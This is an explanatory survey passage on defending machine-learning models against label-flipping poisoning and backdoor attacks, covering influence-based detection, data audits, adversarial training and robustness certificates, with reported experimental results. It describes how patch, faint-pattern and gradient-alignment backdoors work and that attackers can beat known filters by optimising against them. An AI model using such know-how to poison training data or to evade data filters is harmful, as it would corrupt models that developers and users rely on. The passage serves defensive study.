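Mei and Zhu suggest that defenders compute the optimal attack on their own data and have a person inspect the examples it would change. To do this, the defender has to guess the attacker's objective. If the data has already been poisoned, the calculation shows which examples an attacker would change next, and these may not be the ones already poisoned.

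### Checking labels by their influence

Koh and Liang proposed a check that needs no such guess. They score each training example by its self-influence, the estimated rise in the model's loss on that example if the learner trained without it:

(1/n) ∇_θ L(zᵢ, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_θ L(zᵢ, θ̂)

A high score means the model fits an example's label largely because it trained on that example. Wrong labels often score highly because the rest of the data supports a different label.

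Self-influence can find errors that ranking by training loss misses. Suppose a line through the origin has to fit four examples with input 1 and label 1, and a fifth with input 4 whose label should be 4 but is 0. The fitted slope is 0.2, and every prediction is off by 0.8. All five losses are therefore equal, so they can't be used to pick out the wrong label. But the mislabelled example has a self-influence of 0.51, against 0.03 for each of the others, because an input of 4 has much more effect on the slope. Retraining without that example would raise its loss by 7.68, so 0.51 is far too low an estimate of the increase, but it still ranks the mislabelled example first.

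In a larger test, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression spam filter on 4,147 Enron emails after flipping a random 10% of the labels. They then simulated a person who checks emails in order of self-influence and corrects any wrong labels. Over 40 repetitions, this repaired the data with fewer checks than checking at random or in order of training loss. Random flips resemble honest mistakes more than an attack, so the result provides little evidence about how well the method finds labels that an attacker has chosen carefully.

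### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Sometimes a defender learns of an attack from a suspicious prediction. Ranking the training data by influence on that prediction often misses the poison or mixes it in with clean examples, because influence estimates are unreliable in deep networks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-Influence*, look instead at how the estimates change when they alter the test image:

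1. Estimate how strongly each training example supports the wrong prediction, using EK-FAC.
2. Blur, rotate or recolour the test image, pair it with a different label chosen at random, and estimate the support again.
3. Repeat this with several alterations, and flag the training examples whose support falls sharply in nearly all of them.
4. Retrain without the flagged examples.

With cross-entropy loss, switching the test label from class a to class b changes the gradient of the test loss by ∇(f_a − f_b), the gradient of the same score gap that determines the effect of flipping a training label. The fall in support therefore measures how far a training example pushes the attacker's class above another class on that image. Changing only the label found nearly all the poison in four of six tests, but it also flagged many clean images. Altering the image as well at least doubled the share of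 flagged images that were poisoned.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images (1%), and on CIFAR-100, with 125 or 350. The attacks used a patch trigger, a faint pattern over the whole image, or Geiping and colleagues' gradient alignment. After retraining, the attack success rate was below 5% in all six combinations. Removing the examples with the highest plain EK-FAC scores achieved this in only three. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10:

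| Attack | Delta-Influence: poison found | Delta-Influence: flagged images that were poison | EK-FAC: poison found | EK-FAC: flagged images that were poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern | 100% | 13.3% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Patch | 99.1% | 17.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Gradient alignment | 19.4% | 3.3% | 17.4% | 0.8% |

Both methods discard a lot of clean data. To remove the 500 images with the faint pattern, Delta-Influence also deletes about 3,300 clean ones, while EK-FAC deletes about a third of the training set.

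Delta-Influence found less than a fifth of the poison in a gradient alignment attack, yet removing what it flagged stopped the attack. When Li and colleagues removed only the poison it had missed, the attack still worked every time. A few of the 500 poisoned images evidently caused almost all of the attack's effect.

Some of Delta-Influence's advantage over EK-FAC comes from combining many weak signals. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, removing a patch backdoor using one known bad prediction left the network with 79.7% accuracy with Delta-Influence and 68.7% with EK-FAC. With ten known bad predictions and a similar voting rule for EK-FAC, the accuracies were 79.9% and 77.8%. The defender must first catch at least one bad prediction. Starting from a known poisoned training image did not work on CIFAR-10.

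### Auditing data before training

Dey and Islam also tried to detect the 1,500 labels that Jha and colleagues' backdoor attack flips in CIFAR-10. One of their checks counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label. An image's neighbours depend on the features used to compare images, so Dey and Islam kept the check fixed and changed only the features.

The check's score is the probability that it ranks a random flipped example as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. For a backdoor that turns dogs into cats, the check scored 0.546 using features from the poisoned network and 0.967 using features from DINOv2, a public image model that was not trained on these labels. Features from the victim's type of network, trained on clean labels, gave 0.995, so the poisoned network's low score came from fitting the flipped labels. Self-influence also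 relies on a model trained on the suspect labels, so it may have the same problem.

A good detection score does not guarantee a safe model. Confident Learning, a standard way to find label errors, scored higher than Dey and Islam's preferred audit on two of four class pairs, but on dogs and cats its attack success after retraining was 2.6 times as high. Delta-Influence's ranking scored 0.38 against gradient alignment on CIFAR-10, which is worse than guessing, but the method still stopped the attack. Defenders should therefore judge a filter by retraining on the data it keeps.

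The preferred audit compares each image's features with the average features of every class. Against the backdoor that makes the model classify trucks as deer, it deleted 6% of the data and gave higher accuracy and lower attack success than SPECTRE, an established defence that deleted 20%. On the three harder class pairs, about a quarter of the attack's success remained after the audit.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters pairs of images and text without training the victim's model. It uses influence functions only to reason about what poisoned examples must have in common. To first order, the effects of these examples add up, so a small set can change a model only if their gradients reinforce one another. Examples that do this tend to share a pattern, such as a repeated phrase or a link between one kind of image and another kind of caption. *TraceGuard* uses public image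 and text models to search for these patterns.

Across 19 combinations of attack and model, the defence removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. When models were trained on the remaining data, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 combinations. The defence also removed data from datasets that contained no poison.

Attackers who knew which filter was in use have defeated it by optimising their attacks against it, as Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*.

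### Training against a simulated attacker

A learner can train against simulated poisoning instead of removing poison from its data. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) does this for support vector machines with a method called FLORAL. The method is a bilevel game with Mei and Zhu's levels swapped. The learner solves the outer problem, and a simulated attacker solves the inner one by responding to the current model.

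In each round, the attacker ranks the training examples by their multipliers and flips the labels of a random k of the top 2k. The learner then takes one gradient step on the flipped data and brings its multipliers back into the permitted range. The next round starts from the original labels. The attacker needs no inverse Hessian because the multipliers show which labels matter most.

Bal and colleagues tested FLORAL on Moon, an artificial set of 2,000 points in two dimensions, and on 50,000 film reviews from IMDB. For the reviews, both support vector machines used features from RoBERTa, a language model that also served as the neural network in the comparison. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test data:

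| Data | Labels poisoned | FLORAL | Ordinary support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 0% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| Moon | 10% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 85.5% |
| Moon | 15% | 91.7% | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Moon | 20% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 78.7% |
| Moon | 25% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 64.7% |
| IMDB | 0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| IMDB | 25% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 86.1% |
| IMDB | 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 77.2% |

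On the Moon dataset, simulating an attacker clearly helped once the poisoning level reached 15%. On the reviews, FLORAL beat RoBERTa by nine points at the highest poisoning level, but almost all of that gain came from the choice of classifier, since an ordinary support vector machine on RoBERTa's features came within about half a point of FLORAL.

Bal and colleagues prove that the game converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium. Their result concerns the training procedure and does not bound how much a real attacker could reduce the model's accuracy.

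### What a certificate proves

A failed gradient attack shows only that one search found no damaging change. In the two-example fit, the attacker who started from the clean labels found a gradient of zero and stopped, although lowering the second label could have more than tripled the loss.

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given budget can do more than a stated amount of damage. For the two-example fit, a defender can produce one by hand. When the attacker changes the second label by δ, the loss is 0.2 + 0.2δ². This function is convex, so its maximum on any interval is at an endpoint. If δ must lie between −1.5 and 1, the defender can compute the loss at those two values, and the larger result bounds the loss for every allowed attack.

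This certificate is exact because some attack reaches the limit. Most certificates are looser. They never overstate a model's robustness, but they may classify a safe model as vulnerable.

Certificates against poisoning go back to Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. Suppose that a fixed filter discards outliers and the attacker adds k points that pass it. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's total loss on the clean data is no larger than its total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. Training minimises that combined loss, so any other parameters θ would give at least as much. For every θ, therefore,

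clean loss of the poisoned model ≤ clean loss at θ + k × (largest loss at θ on any point that passes the filter)

The right-hand side does not depend on which points the attacker chose. The defender minimises it over θ, which is a convex problem if the loss is convex.

Suppose the attacker adds one point to the two-example fit, with input 1 and any label from 0 to 4. The bound is smallest at θ = 1.67, where it limits the total clean loss to 3.67. The worst attack, a label of 4, raises that loss from 0.4 to 0.94. The bound is about four times that final loss because it includes the model's loss on the poisoned point itself.

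Voting provides another kind of certificate. The defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. One flipped label can affect only one classifier. If 600 classifiers vote for one class and 200 for another, it takes about 200 flips to change the result. This works for any classifier, but it is often too pessimistic because it assumes that a single flip always changes a vote.

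### Neural networks as kernel machines

To certify a neural network exactly, a defender must know how it responds to every permitted change in the training data. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) simplify this problem in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* by studying infinitely wide networks. If such a network trains with a support vector machine's loss, it makes the same predictions as a support vector machine that uses the neural tangent kernel. This kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction on another, averaged over random initial weights.

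From there they follow Mei and Zhu and replace training with its KKT conditions, but they solve the resulting problem exactly. The difficulty is that the conditions multiply each label y by a multiplier α, and both can change. Since y is either 1 or −1 and α lies between 0 and C, four linear inequalities can replace the product z = αy:

−α ≤ z ≤ α and α − C(1 − y) ≤ z ≤ C(1 + y) − α

When y = 1, the constraints force z to equal α, and when y = −1, they force it to equal −α. Similar steps remove the other products and leave a mixed-integer linear program, a linear problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can then find the worst set of label flips. The multipliers here change with the data, unlike in Mei and Zhu's attack. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) had earlier handled changes to features in a similar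 way, but its method was not exact.

The program needs three yes-or-no variables per labelled example, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore worked with graph networks, which classify linked items such as research papers and can learn from very few labels. They used 10 labelled items per class, or 20 for one dataset.

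The smallest attack flipped 5% of the labels, or one of the 20 labels in a two-class version of the Cora-ML dataset. Against that attack, 79% of the most robust network's test predictions were both correct and certified, compared with 23% for an ordinary network that ignored the links. With four flips, an attacker who could choose different flips for each test item could change any prediction. But a real attacker has to choose one set of flips before training, and with that restriction more than 40% of the predictions on 50 test items were safe in every graph network compared.

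Mohgaonkar and colleagues extended the method to all 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 by making C very small, which means strong regularisation. If C is small enough, every multiplier equals C whatever the labels are, so the inner problem no longer has to be solved. For two classes, the prediction on a test image is then the sign of Σᵢ yᵢQᵢ, where Qᵢ is the kernel value between that image and training image i.

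Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term. If the terms are 5, 3, 1 and −2, they add up to 7, and flipping the first label lowers the total to −3, which changes the prediction. The attacker does best by flipping the labels with the largest terms first. This method can fail when the total has to hit an exact target, but here it only has to cross zero, so the number of flips the method takes is the exact certificate.

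On CIFAR-10, the method still certified some correct predictions against 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. In an earlier evaluation, the voting method certified none beyond 500 flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also improved the voting method by calculating how many flips each classifier can withstand. When the classifiers used strongly regularised kernel regression, the median guarantee was 219 flips with ten parts and 173 with 1,000.

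These guarantees are for simple models. The CIFAR-10 network had one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, and took its features from a separate network trained without labels. The outputs of a network of finite width w may differ from the kernel machine's by an amount that shrinks roughly as (ln w)/√w, so the certificate is only approximate. It does not apply to the ResNet-32 in which Jha and colleagues planted a backdoor by flipping 1,000 labels.

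### Bounds for linear classifiers

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* gives upper and lower bounds on the number of label flips needed to change one prediction. For the upper bound, it adds many copies of the test point with the attacker's label to the training data, trains a linear classifier and counts the original labels that this classifier gets wrong. Flipping those labels would make the classifier fit the data perfectly. For the lower bound, it splits the data into small parts, solves the problem exactly on each part with a mixed-integer program and adds up the results.

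The method ran on 15 datasets with 1,335 to 80,136 training examples, and each bound took a few minutes at most per test point. The average upper bound ranged from about 1% to 31% of the labels. The lower bounds were much weaker, and for five datasets they averaged zero. On the largest dataset, which contains census data, the lower bound averaged 87 label flips and the upper bound averaged 2,542, so the range was too wide to tell how safe a typical prediction was.

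Even a high lower bound does not certify an ordinary learner, because the definition requires the new classifier to fit every training label after the flips, while ordinary training tolerates errors. Suppose that 100 training examples have the same input, 51 are labelled A and 49 are labelled B, and the test input is almost identical. Flipping two labels from A to B gives B the majority and changes a typical learner's answer. Under the definition, all 100 labels must agree, so the attacker needs 49 flips to turn every B into an A. This works because a linear classifier can still put its boundary between the two inputs and label the test input B. The large upper bounds may therefore partly reflect data that no linear classifier fits well.

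### Certifying a whole training run

The kernel certificates assume that training reaches a minimum. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* drops this assumption by encoding every gradient descent step as a constraint in a mixed-integer program that also includes the attacker's choices and the final test. The method is an exact counterpart to unrolling and covers changes to features as well as labels.

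As the solver runs, it tightens a lower and an upper bound on the worst damage an attack could do. Each solution it finds is a working attack, so the damage from that attack is a lower bound. The solver gets the upper bound by relaxing the constraints. If the two bounds meet, the certificate is exact, and if time runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

The models in the experiments had a single linear layer, and the datasets had between 80 and 320 training examples. On an artificial dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only for budgets of five flips or fewer. For budgets of up to about four flips, retraining on every combination of flips could identify the worst attack. Four flips among 100 labels give almost four million combinations.

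Faster methods instead compute a range for the parameters after each training step and use it as the input to the next. The ranges widen as training continues, and in all these experiments they became too wide to certify any test prediction. The exact certificate is much tighter, but it holds only for one set of initial parameters and one order of the training data, so a defender who changes the random seed has to recompute it.
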